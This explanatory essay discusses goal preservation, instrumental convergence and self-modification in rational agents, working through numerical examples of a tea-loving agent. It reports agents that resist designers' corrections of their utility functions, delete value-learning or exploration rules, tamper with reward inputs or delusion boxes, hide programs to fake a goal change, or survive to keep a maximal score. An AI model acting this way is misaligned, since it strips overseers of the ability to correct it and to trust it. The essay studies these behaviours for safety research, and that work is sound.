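An agent that uses calculations like these will sometimes accept a new goal. Suppose a coffee company offers the tea-lover enough supplies for 25 cups instead of ten if it installs the coin-toss patch. The agent accepts because an even chance of making 25 cups of tea is worth 12.5 cups, more than the ten it could make otherwise. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* has similar cases, such as a very poor system that takes payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that accepts changes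 that preserve some of its goals to avoid destruction.

Omohundro lists three further exceptions, which all arise because the utility function is a physical thing stored somewhere in the world:

- The utility function might be about itself. If an agent's utility is the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, it does best by rewriting the stored function. Omohundro considers this an obscure design that nobody is likely to want.
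- The function might take up a lot of storage. The agent could then gain by deleting parts that it never expects to use.
- A new function might deter an enemy. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman. An agent could start to value retribution, even at a cost to itself, and let others see that it has done so.

In Shulman's case, the agent adopts a goal it would otherwise regard as wasteful. Suppose a thief threatens to smash all ten of the tea-lover's cups unless it hands over four. If it gives in, it keeps six. If it had visibly rewritten itself to prefer a fight, the thief would probably have left it alone. Even with a one-in-ten chance that the thief attacks anyway and smashes everything, the rewrite leaves the tea-lover with nine cups on average. Its present goal therefore favours the rewrite, even though the rewrite gives up part of that goal.

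### Which function does the scoring

All of these results change if the agent scores each future by the utility function it will have in that future.

| | Scored by the present function | Scored by the later function |
|---|---|---|
| Learning patch, keep | 9 | 9 |
| Learning patch, remove | 5 | 5 |
| Replacement patch, keep | 5 | 10 |
| Replacement patch, remove | 10 | 10 |

The learning patch gets the same scores in both columns because its later scores are conditional expectations of the function the agent started with. The replacement patch's scores depend on the column. Under the later function, the agent has no reason to remove the patch, because it will make ten cups of whatever it then values with or without it. If the patch gave two points for each cup of coffee instead of one, the agent would have a reason to keep it, since an even chance of 10 or 20 points averages 15. An agent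 that scores the future by its later function would score even higher if it rewrote that function to give everything the highest possible score.

Everitt and colleagues formalise this choice with three kinds of agent, which they call hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. In their model, the agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at every step. A utility that arrives one step later counts for only a fraction $\gamma$ as much, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The most an agent can ever get is therefore

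$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 10 if $\gamma$ is 0.9. Their example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. Its utility function is the reward. The agent discovers a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move, and the command can set its utility function to 1 whatever happens on the board.

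To compare the three agents using made-up numbers, suppose honest play earns an average of 0.6 per step, and an agent with no interest in chess earns only 0.1. Let $u_t$ be the agent's current utility function, $u_{t+1}$ the one its action installs, $\pi$ its current policy, $\pi_{t+1}$ the policy it will follow after the modification, and $h$ the history up to the end of the next step. The value of an action, $Q$, is the utility of that step plus the discounted value $V$ of everything after it.

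The *hedonistic* agent scores every step by the function it will have by then:

$$Q^{\text{he}} = E[\,u_{t+1}(h) + \gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h)\,]$$

Continuing to play honestly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Installing the constant function is worth 10, so the agent installs it. Everitt and colleagues' Theorem 14 generalises this. No policy can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, and one that always installs the constant function reaches that value, so installing it is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. The formula above predicts later actions from the current policy, but the theorem still holds if the agent correctly predicts how the modification will change its behaviour, because the fault lies in scoring the future by the later function.

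An agent that already has a perfect score has nothing left to gain from playing chess. In the worst case, according to Everitt and colleagues, it cares only about surviving to keep that score, and it may be hard to stop. They compare it to a computer virus, which is a very simple survival agent. In milder cases, the agent is indifferent to being switched off.

The *ignorant* agent scores the future by its current function, but it predicts its later actions as if its current policy will always choose them:

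$$Q^{\text{ig}} = E[\,u_t(h) + \gamma V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h)\,]$$

An ignorant agent expects to go on playing good chess even after the modification, so both options are worth 6. By Theorem 15, any two policies that differ only in one self-modification have the same value to such an agent. It doesn't seek out the constant function, but it may still install that function or damage its own circuits. In the drinks example, an ignorant tea-lover expects to make tea whatever happens to its utility function, so keeping and removing the replacement patch are both worth 10 to it. It wouldn't give up even one cup of tea to remove the patch.

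An agent of this kind may still know that it can modify itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that its model of the world could include self-modification while its planning still used the ignorant value function. Designers could therefore choose whether an agent plans around future changes to its goal. An agent built not to do so has no incentive to resist the patch, but it also has no incentive to avoid an accident that would ruin its goal.

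The *realistic* agent scores the future by its current function and predicts its actions from the policy it will actually have:

$$Q^{\text{re}} = E[\,u_t(h) + \gamma V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}(h)\,]$$

If the agent installs the constant function, it still earns 0.6 for its current move but only 0.1 for each later move, because it will no longer care how it plays. The total is 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. Honest play is worth 6, so the agent keeps its current utility function.

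| | Keep playing honestly | Install the constant function |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

Omohundro's argument therefore applies only to realistic agents. Everitt and colleagues warn that this matters in practice because many AI systems use reinforcement learning, in which an agent optimises the utility it receives at each step. They see a hedonistic incentive in that design.

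### Why later versions stay loyal

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its first utility function. They concede that a realistic agent performs well by this measure almost by definition, since it maximises that function. They also prove, in their Theorem 16, that if the agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy it later installs will choose actions that are just as good, by the first utility function, as those the initial policy would have chosen.

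The proof starts with an agent considering a policy that would act suboptimally after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so installing this policy has strictly lower expected value than keeping the original. The agent therefore installs only policies that act optimally at the next step. The same reasoning applies when the new policy chooses its own successor. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting itself to run faster. It can also install a policy that would act badly after a history that its own choices rule out.

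The theorem assumes an agent whose initial policy is already optimal for its utility function. A tea-lover with a replacement patch doesn't meet this condition, because its initial policy is to run the patch, which is worth 5 when 10 is available. If the agent can choose its next step by the realistic value function, it will first modify itself by deleting the patch. The theorem then applies, and the agent has no reason to make further changes, except harmless ones. Deleting the patch preserves the agent's goal, just as leaving the code alone does for an agent without a patch.

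Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* contains an earlier and weaker result. In Proposition 4, he proves that an agent will never change its policy if it does so only for a strict improvement and the environment can neither read nor write its program. The proof is by contradiction. If another policy were strictly better now, it would also be strictly better after at least one possible observation. But the original policy already picks the best available combination of action and next policy at that point, so no other policy can be strictly better.

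Hibbard defends the requirement of a strict improvement by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain. Everitt and colleagues object that this argument relies too heavily on the requirement. Proposition 4 shows only that some optimal policy does not modify itself, which is true even for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent never sees a strict gain in any modification, so the requirement would protect it by accident. Without the requirement, it might break a tie by choosing a modification that ruins it. Theorem 16 holds however a realistic agent breaks ties.

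According to Hibbard, Schmidhuber concluded that his Gödel machine could rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite was useful according to its current one. A Gödel machine with the tea-lover's patch would need to prove that removing the patch raised the expected number of cups of tea. The proof takes two lines of arithmetic in this example, but in a more complicated world it could be long or impossible to find, and the machine would keep running the patch until it found one.

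Hibbard argues that this reasoning does not prevent an agent from improving its beliefs, even though a new model of the world makes predictions that look wrong by the old one. In his account, the agent evaluates a model by how well it fits past observations, whereas it evaluates a change to its utility function by what the change would bring about. Past observations can therefore give it a reason to adopt a new model even if it would not have chosen one based on the old model's predictions.

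These results don't prevent an agent from tampering with the information its utility function receives. Everitt and colleagues' chess agent values reward, so even if it is realistic, it might alter the chess program to send it high rewards when it is losing. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau analyse agents that can use a "delusion box" to control their own inputs. They conclude that the box undermines the utility functions of agents that seek reward, a goal or correct predictions, but not those of agents that seek knowledge.

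Hibbard restates their argument for the agent that seeks reward. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and suppose that honest behaviour earns 0.6 on average if it does. Trying the box is worth at least $P$, because a working box gives a reward of 1. Behaving honestly is worth at most $0.6P + (1-P)$, because the agent can earn at most 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box if $P$ is above about 0.71, while keeping the utility function its designers gave it. Omohundro makes a similar point about a chess robot whose goal is to increase a counter of games won. The robot can increase the counter without winning games, so he recommends stating goals in terms of what the designers want to happen in the world.

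### What a realistic agent removes along with its patch

By the sums for the learning patch, the agent has a strong reason to keep it, yet Everitt and colleagues list value learning among the problems with realistic agents. They warn that a realistic agent will want to turn itself into a non-learning agent if the designers make its initial utility function change as it learns. The difference is in the agent's initial utility function. The learning patch was worth 9 because the agent scored its choices by a function that depends on which drink is right. Suppose the designers instead made the scores in its memory its whole goal, so that at the start it values every cup of tea or coffee at half a point.

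If the agent can also serve a tray with six cups of each drink, the tray is again worth 6 under the starting scores, while ten cups of either drink are worth 5. Keeping the patch would make the agent follow the signal and abandon the tray, so it deletes the patch and serves the tray whatever the signal is.

This is a loss for the designers, who wanted the right drink. The agent would have made nine right cups on average with the patch but makes six without it. The patch, the signal and the numbers in memory are the same as before. Without the tray, the agent would be indifferent between keeping and deleting the patch, since ten cups of either drink are worth 5 by its starting scores. Any small disadvantage to running the patch would then be enough to make the agent delete it.

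Everitt and colleagues expect realistic agents to remove some rules that have nothing to do with goals. Many learning programs explore, for example by occasionally taking a random action, because otherwise they may get stuck with a wrong model of the world. A random action usually looks worse than the best known one, given the agent's current beliefs. A realistic agent may therefore delete the exploration rule and never make the observation that would have corrected those beliefs. For the same reason, it will resist designers who try to correct a wrongly specified initial utility function.

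### Agents that make mistakes

The realistic agent in Theorem 16 always finds the best action and knows how each action would modify it. Everitt and colleagues would like the agent to learn these effects instead. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines four ways an agent could be slightly imperfect. The agent may choose actions that are not quite the best, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future too heavily. The damage from self-modification can grow over time only when the agent chooses actions imperfectly.

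They describe an imperfect optimiser by a number $\epsilon$. At the start, the agent's expected discounted utility is at most $\epsilon$ below the best possible. After $t$ steps in which it could modify itself, the expected loss of future utility, measured from that point on, can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent begins within 1% of the maximum of 10. The possible loss is about 0.29 at step 11, 2.4 at step 31 and the full 10 by step 45.

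The cause is discounting. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ from the start, so the agent can overlook a huge loss if it is far enough away. Tětek and colleagues prove that this can happen with an agent that has one good action and one worthless action. Each of its policies installs the next policy in a fixed sequence. With the numbers above, the policies for the first 44 steps take the good action, and all later policies take the worthless one. The loss measured from the first step is just under 0.1, so the agent counts as nearly optimal when it begins.

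The agent could fail in this way without modifying itself, because a fixed policy that tracks the time could also act well for 44 steps and then badly forever. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent in their comparison that doesn't modify itself is within $\epsilon$ of optimal after every possible history, which rules out such a policy. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that plans afresh at each step with the same small error. Self-modification is dangerous for this agent because one small error can lead it to replace the planner that would have kept later errors small.

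An agent that optimises perfectly but has imperfect knowledge doesn't get worse in this way. If its utility function is wrong by at most $\epsilon = 0.01$ at each step, and $\gamma$ is again 0.9, it can lose up to $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma) = 0.2$ at any point, whether or not it can modify itself. If its probabilities are wrong by at most 0.01 instead, the limit is about 1.65. These losses don't accumulate through self-modification because the agent makes only changes that are harmless by its own slightly mistaken standards. But it also has no reason to correct the mistake in its utility function, so it preserves that function, mistake included.

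Heavy discounting can make an agent lose a lot of utility, even though the loss doesn't grow. Suppose the agent uses a discount factor of 0.9 when the correct one is 0.99. It can have full utility for the first seven steps and none afterwards, or none for the first seven steps and full utility forever after. It values the first option at 5.2 and the second at 4.8, so it chooses the first. With the correct discount factor, the first is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2. The agent makes this mistake whether or not it can rewrite itself.

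Tětek and colleagues also correct Theorem 16. They argue that later policies are as good as the first only with probability 1, not in every possible case, and say that a counterexample to the original statement is easy to find. The correction makes little difference here because both papers assume a finite set of observations, each with a positive probability at every step. No finite sequence of observations therefore has probability zero, and an exception could occur only without that assumption.

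The result about imperfect optimisers is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate. They limit the size of each error but don't model how often errors of different sizes occur, and they leave out any human operators who might step in. The growing loss matters to designers who care about later years and used a discount factor only to make the calculations manageable. Someone who really discounts the future as the agent does wouldn't mind it, since the loss viewed from the start never exceeds $\epsilon$.

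An imperfect agent may also be slow to remove a replacement patch. Suppose the tea-lover has a discount factor of 0.9 and tolerates losses of up to 0.1. The patch will lose it 5 points when the coin lands, but if the toss is 44 steps away, the discounted loss is only about 0.05, so the agent can leave the patch in place and still count as nearly optimal. To stay within 0.1 of the best as time passes, it must deal with the patch by the time the toss is 37 steps away, when the discounted loss first exceeds 0.1. Before then, the same tolerance could lead it to install a patch that it would later want to remove.

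## Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

Suppose the tea-lover could delete its replacement patch tonight but leaves it running. Tomorrow the coin lands tails and it makes ten cups of coffee. Judged by tonight's utility function, leaving the patch in place means five fewer expected cups of tea, so a realistic agent would have deleted it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that the tea-lover was not irrational to leave it.

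Their target is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed. According to the thesis, a few intermediate aims, such as surviving, gaining resources and keeping one's goals, help with almost any final goal, so we could expect a very intelligent agent to pursue them even if we knew nothing else about what it wanted.

### The timing problem

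Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing the ends themselves for reasons. Ends-rationality can't guarantee that goals last, because an agent might reflect on a goal and find no good reason for it. Defenders of the convergence thesis don't rely on it anyway. They usually also accept the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. That leaves means-rationality, and the argument then goes as follows:

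1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has, and requires nothing for the sake of goals it doesn't have.
2. As long as an agent still has a goal, it has not yet failed at that goal by abandoning it.
3. Once it has abandoned the goal, the goal is no longer one of its own, so it doesn't have to take the means to it.
4. At no time, then, does the agent fail to take a required means to a goal it has at that time.
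5. Means-rationality therefore doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

For example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to drop this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal.

In the online discussion of the paper, Southan accepts that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and is usually rational. The claim is only that abandoning the goal isn't irrational either. Some agents may have other reasons to keep a goal, for instance if losing it would make their lives go worse, but the convergence thesis is supposed to cover even agents that have no well-being.

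Some of the philosophy of instrumental rationality supports the argument that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes an instrumentally rational person as one who "adopts suitable means to her ends". On the wide-scope reading, it is irrational to have an end, believe that some means is necessary for it, and not intend the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to avoid this: intend the means, drop the end, or give up the belief. An agent that drops its end therefore meets the requirement. Critics of this reading object that giving up the belief seems less rational than the other two.

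### What the agent knows when it decides

Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal before the second and never finish. She doesn't press it. According to the timing argument, she is rational on both days, because she paints on the first and no longer has the goal on the second. Critics reply that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue, can foresee that it won't be, and pressing the button is a necessary means to what she wants.

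Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They grant that it is normally irrational for an agent to give up the means it will later need for its goal, as Marian would if she threw away her brushes. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal to fail at. The critics answer that means-rationality is about taking means, so an agent can violate it before failing at its goal. They say Marian is irrational on the first day if that is when she throws away her brushes.

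The critics have the stronger argument. A woman might want her sister to inherit her house but knowingly sign a will that leaves it to a stranger. By the time the will takes effect, she is dead and has no goals, so she never fails at a goal while she has it. But she has still failed to take the means to what she wanted. Anyone who excuses Marian but not this woman has to explain why abandoning a goal is different from losing it by dying.

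Marian is irrational on the wide-scope reading too. Until her goal lapses, she has the end, believes that pressing the button is necessary for it, and doesn't intend to press it, which is the combination that the reading rules out. An agent that dropped its goal at the moment it decided to would not be irrational on this reading, but the tea-lover that leaves its patch running overnight is more like Marian.

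Other critics think the argument works only for extremely short-sighted agents. Suppose a paperclip-maker can take an action that immediately makes as many paperclips as any other action but changes its goal to making cakes. An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips that exist right now has no objection, but one whose utility is the number that will ever exist refuses, because it would make fewer paperclips afterwards. Southan replies that the argument isn't about any particular utility function and doesn't predict what an agent will do.

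Southan also suggests that an agent could judge the future by its current goal but ignore failures that happen after it has dropped that goal. Ronya would then expect no relevant failures whether she kept her goal or dropped it. This tie depends on counting failures instead of successes. If the tea-lover counts the cups of tea it makes while it wants tea, keeping its goal scores 10 and dropping it scores 0. If it counts the cups it wants and doesn't get, both options score 0 only if success is certain. If the drinks machine has a one-in-ten chance of breaking, the tea-lover expects to miss one cup if it keeps its goal and none if it drops it, so an agent that minimised this count would do best to have no goals.

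Part of the disagreement is over what a goal is. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. Some critics think that having a goal includes caring whether it is achieved, as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, and that an agent that cares in this way will resist losing the goal. Southan doubts that every final goal must involve such caring, since a superintelligence might be very unlike a human, but finds it plausible that AI systems will have goals that they protect. The reason to expect goal preservation would then be the kind of agent that people are likely to build, rather than rationality alone.

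Leaving the patch running may or may not be irrational for the tea-lover, depending on what means-rationality demands of an agent that is about to lose its goal. But what the tea-lover does depends on how it scores the future, and a realistic tea-lover will delete the patch either way. The timing problem therefore doesn't affect the results about realistic agents. It does give another reason to doubt that every rational agent is realistic, a claim that Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic and ignorant agents had already made doubtful.

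### How strongly random desires favour their own preservation

Even if most agents have some reason to keep their goals, that reason could be weak. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for expecting AI systems to disempower humanity needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's version also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow makes the thesis precise enough to calculate with by asking how likely an agent with random desires is to choose each option.

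The agent is an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. There is a finite number of ways the world could turn out, and a function $D$ gives each of them a number for how well it satisfies her desires. We don't know these numbers, and our uncertainty about them meets three main conditions:

- Each world has the same expected number.
- The probabilities for each world's number are symmetric around that expected value.
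- Learning the numbers for some worlds reveals nothing about the numbers for the others.

Sia knows her own desires and maximises expected utility. Gallow proves that, under these assumptions, each act in a one-off choice between two is equally likely to be the better one. A bias appears when one choice leads to another. Suppose Sia first decides whether to keep her desires or change them, and then chooses tea or coffee. If she changes them, her new desires will make her choose coffee. If she cares only about the drink, she never has a reason to change her desires. Half the time she already prefers coffee and is indifferent between keeping and changing them, and the other half she prefers tea and keeps them.

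Sia might also care about whether her desires change, so Gallow counts keeping them and getting coffee as a different outcome from changing them and getting coffee. She keeps her desires if

$$\max\{D(\text{keep, tea}),\ D(\text{keep, coffee})\} > D(\text{change, coffee})$$

The left-hand side is the larger of two random numbers and the right-hand side is a single random number, so she is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If all three numbers come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, and the probability is 2/3. Gallow's conditions don't require identical distributions, and without that assumption the probability lies between 1/2 and 3/4. It is near 1/2 if the number for the changed world varies far more than the other two, and near 3/4 if it varies far less.

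The bias grows with the number of options. If Sia could choose among nine drinks after keeping her desires, but would always choose coffee after changing them, the probability of keeping them would be 9/10, assuming identical distributions. According to Gallow, the same mechanism biases her towards any choice that allows more choices later.

The result also assumes that Sia is a sophisticated chooser, who predicts what she will want later and plans around it. A resolute chooser picks the best overall plan and sticks to it, even if she would later prefer to do something else. Keeping her desires is useful to Sia only because they will control what she does. If she could change them and still carry out a plan to choose tea, she would have two possible outcomes on each side, and the probability would fall back to 1/2.

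These odds measure an outsider's ignorance of what Sia wants, not the strength of her own reasons. The tea-lover cares only about tea, so it certainly prefers to keep that goal. Gallow also grants for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, although training an agent for a task may well make it more likely to want to do it.

Gallow assigns probabilities to Sia's desires but not to the decisions she might face, and so claims only that she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them in "a great many decisions". Critics have complained that modelling one-off choices leaves out the main reason for instrumental convergence, which is that an agent can put itself in a better position to pursue its goals later. Gallow replies that the paper starts with the easy cases and then moves on to sequences of choices. The complaint is weak against the result about desires, because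 that result already comes from a two-stage choice.

### When changing a goal serves the goal

One of Gallow's examples shows that the bias can't hold in every decision. Suppose Sia must push one of two buttons in each round, and all she wants is to push the left one as often as possible. Pushing either button makes pushing the other her only goal. If she always protected her goal, she would push the right button every time and never get what she wanted. If she pushes the left button, she loses her goal, but her next version pushes the right button, which restores her original goal. Over ten rounds, she pushes the left button five times instead of never.

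Omohundro's three exceptions (self-reference, storage and deterrence) show that an agent will not always keep its utility function. In each case, though, the agent changes its function because it evaluates the future by its present one, which is the same reasoning that usually leads it to keep that function.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, extend the case of deterrence to bargaining in general. They hold that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects to do better by its current one. This condition is usually met only if the agent cares how others treat it and others can at least partly observe its function. The agent can't get the better treatment by keeping its old function and acting as the new one recommends, because others respond to the function itself.

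In one game, Alice can treat a tea-loving agent well or badly, and the agent promises her a reward for treating it well. Suppose good treatment gives the agent ten cups of tea, bad treatment gives it two, and the reward uses up three. Once Alice has treated it well, the agent does best to break its promise and keep all ten cups. Alice foresees this and treats it badly. If the agent visibly gives itself a large penalty for breaking promises, Alice can trust it, and it ends up with seven cups instead of two.

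A good reputation can also make promises credible if the parties expect to deal with each other again. But an agent that can rewrite itself has less to lose by cheating, since it could win back trust by rewriting itself again. Miller and colleagues conclude that others will put less weight on its reputation. Others may even treat its failure to make itself honest as a sign that it is dishonest.

An agent can also hurt itself by making itself unable to lie. Suppose it has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave the castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and raid the surrounding fields if they are unsure. An agent that can't lie will announce a strong castle, so the attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If an untouched castle is worth 10, a raid leaves 7 and destruction leaves 0, this agent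 gets 5 on average. If the attackers know the agent can lie, they can't trust what it says and always raid the fields, so it gets 7.

Other changes help an agent to take advantage of its opponents:

- Two agents have to agree on how to split 100 dollars, or both get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than 80 dollars can probably get 80, but two such agents get nothing.
- An agent can deter blackmailers as the tea-lover deterred the thief, by making itself hate to give in. It may be hard to write this into a utility function, however, because the agent also has to tell blackmail apart from hard bargaining.
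- A paperclip-maker that expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, and so add to the total it originally wanted to increase.

In these cases, the agent may keep most of its original goal and add a new term to it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a more powerful AI kidnaps a paperclip-maker and orders it to give up its goal completely and adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, obeying best serves the paperclip-maker's original goal.

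An agent that obeys does not preserve its goal, since its later versions won't pursue paperclips. So the bargaining cases are counterexamples to goal preservation as a universal rule about behaviour, even though they follow from the argument usually given for it. They don't contradict Hibbard's proof that an agent won't change its policy, because he assumes the environment can't read the agent's program. Miller and colleagues prefer to treat them as counterexamples to a strong orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in any environment. A more intelligent agent would understand bargaining better, so its intelligence would affect which goal it ended up with.

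A series of such changes can destroy the original goal even if each one looks good to the agent at the time. Suppose a paperclip-maker and a thumbtack-maker form an alliance, and each rewrites itself to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose fighting would leave 40 of each product, while giving in would leave 100 thumbtacks and no paperclips. If each item counts for half a point, fighting scores 40 and giving in scores 50, so the former paperclip-maker gives in. Its original utility function, which counted only paperclips, would have scored fighting at 40 and giving in at 0.

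The paperclip-maker could have prevented this by including a condition in the first change that it would accept later changes only if they were also good by its original function. But its partner has less reason to trust an agent whose new goal is so easy to undo. The paperclip-maker would do better still by its original function if it could fake the change, perhaps by hiding a program that would later restore its old goal. But once it really has the new goal, it has a reason to find and delete that program, just as the tea-lover has a reason to delete its patch.

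How much of its goal an agent gives up depends on its competitors. Miller and colleagues imagine many agents with the same technology, competing for resources so scarce that any agent slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies. Each agent devotes a fraction $p$ of its utility function to influencing the others and $1-p$ to its original goals. If a higher $p$ brings in more resources and the agents can't agree on a limit, $p$ approaches 1. An agent far more powerful than any other doesn't need to bargain, and Miller and colleagues expect it would probably keep its original utility function.

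## Whether self-improving agents turn into expected utility maximisers

An agent can protect its utility function only if it has a consistent one, and many designs don't. Omohundro claims that agents without one would give themselves one. He titled a section of his 2008 paper "AIs will want to be rational", and by rational he means maximising expected utility. In his AGI-08 talk, he considers a program that wants to play both chess and checkers. Whenever it acts, it has to decide how much of one game to give up for the other, and a utility function lets it make these decisions consistently. According to Omohundro, a system whose preferences don't fit the expected-utility theorem has "vulnerabilities" that waste its resources without any benefit, so a system that could edit itself would want to remove them.

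If he is right, an agent that can rewrite itself will remove the tea-lover's replacement patch, because the patch breaks expected-utility form. The agent should then be a pure expected utility maximiser.

### A money pump for the tea-lover

Suppose the tea-lover owns a coffee machine and ten tokens. Tomorrow it will make drinks with whichever machine it has, and each remaining token will pay for one cup. Tonight, a dealer offers to swap the coffee machine for a tea machine for one token. The patch tosses its coin overnight, and in the morning the dealer offers to reverse the swap for another token. To make the loss certain, let the coin have tails on both sides, so the agent will certainly want coffee by morning.

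The outcome depends on how the agent plans. A *naive* chooser picks the plan that its present utility function ranks highest and assumes it will follow that plan. It expects nine cups of tea, so it buys the tea machine. In the morning it wants coffee and pays to get the old machine back, which leaves it with its original machine and two fewer tokens.

In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz described two remedies for someone who expects to abandon her own plans. She can bind herself in advance or choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. In 1976, Peter Hammond contrasted naive with foresighted choice, using the example of a potential drug addict. She would most like to try the drug and then stop, but once she has tried it she won't want to stop. She ends up addicted if she is naive and never starts if she has foresight.

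A *foresighted* tea-lover predicts that it will reverse the swap in the morning. Since it will make coffee whatever it does tonight, and its present function scores coffee at 0, it has no reason to spend a token. A *resolute* tea-lover, of the kind the philosopher Edward McClennen described in 1990, buys the tea machine, refuses to swap it back in the morning, and makes nine cups of tea that it no longer wants.

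| | Expects tonight | Gets | Gain it sees tonight in deleting the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 9 cups of tea | 8 cups of coffee | 0 |
| Foresighted | 10 cups of coffee | 10 cups of coffee | 9 cups of tea |
| Resolute | 9 cups of tea | 9 cups of tea | 0 |

Only the foresighted agent has a reason to rewrite itself. It loses no tokens, but it wants to delete the patch so that it can buy the tea machine and keep it. The naive agent does lose tokens but doesn't expect to, much like Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent, so it sees nothing to fix. It might learn from repeated losses that it doesn't stick to its plans, but then it would no longer be naive. The resolute agent would gain nothing from deleting its patch, which keeps changing the scores in its memory but doesn't affect which drinks it makes.

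If the coin is fair, foresight doesn't protect the agent from the money pump. Buying the tea machine tonight gives it an even chance of nine cups of tea, worth 4.5, while keeping the coffee machine is worth 0. The foresighted agent therefore pays tonight, knowing there is an even chance it will pay again in the morning. Deleting the patch would raise its expected value from 4.5 to 9, so it would still rather rewrite itself.

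### Armstrong's near-theorem and its conditions

Armstrong gives a more careful version of Omohundro's claim in *Closest stable alternative preferences*. He describes it as "almost a theorem" that an expected utility maximiser is stable under self-modification, and he lists conditions it depends on:

- The utility function has to be a "reasonable" one. A function about its own stored value, like the one among Omohundro's exceptions, presumably isn't.
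- Other agents must care only about what the agent decides, not about how it works inside, and must not put social pressure on it to change. The bargaining cases of Miller and colleagues break this condition, since other agents there respond to the utility function itself.
- The agent's limited memory and computing power must not affect what it wants.
- The agent must have no relevant problems of self-trust, such as doubts about whether its successors will reason soundly. Acausal trade, meaning deals between agents that can't communicate but can predict each other, must not matter either.

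A commenter adds that an agent may be unable to tell whether a modification will work as intended. The modification could then be worth making despite the risk of accidentally changing the agent's preferences.

Armstrong thinks the converse is somewhat stronger: an agent that isn't an expected utility maximiser is under pressure to turn itself into one, or at least into something that behaves like one. Money pumps create this pressure for an agent that satisfies completeness and continuity but violates transitivity or independence. The pressure depends on how often such trades come up, ranging from none for an agent that makes a single decision to a lot for one that makes trillions of related decisions.

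He describes two ways an agent without computational limits could respond. The first is to act as what he calls an unlosing agent. It follows its preferences but records its choices, and whenever its preferences would lead it to complete a losing series of trades, it does something else. An unlosing tea-lover that had bought the tea machine would remember the token it had paid. If the coin then landed tails, it would want coffee but refuse to pay for the swap back.

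The second is to make one "ultra choice" among complete policies, which replaces all the later choices. Take an agent that dislikes risk and scores a gamble by its average minus half its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Such scores can violate independence. The agent prefers four cups for certain to an even chance of ten or none, because the gamble has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, and so scores 2.5. Now suppose it must choose one policy for 100 of these choices. Gambling every time has an average of 500 cups and a standard deviation of only 50, so it scores 475, against 400 for always taking the certain cups. The agent therefore gambles every time, as a maximiser of the expected number of cups would. With six choices or fewer, it would take the four cups each time.

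Real agents can't consult their whole history or consider their whole future, so they can only approximate either method. Armstrong suggests that an agent might keep a history of its decisions until it grew too long to use, then compress the history into a utility function that fits those decisions. He expects limits on storage, computing power and foresight to lead to different stable preferences, and says the agent's original preferences don't determine which approximation it will use.

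### Whose utility function becomes permanent

Armstrong reports that an agent that roughly maximises a function $u$ may converge to maximising the expected value of something other than $u$.

The unlosing tea-lover shows how this can happen. It bought the tea machine because the dealer came before the toss, and it will keep making tea although it now values only coffee. If it had started with a tea machine and first met the dealer after a toss of tails, it would have bought a coffee machine. A later toss of heads would have made it want tea, but it would have refused to swap back. The patch and the starting goal are the same in both cases, but the drink the agent ends up making depends on the order of the offers.

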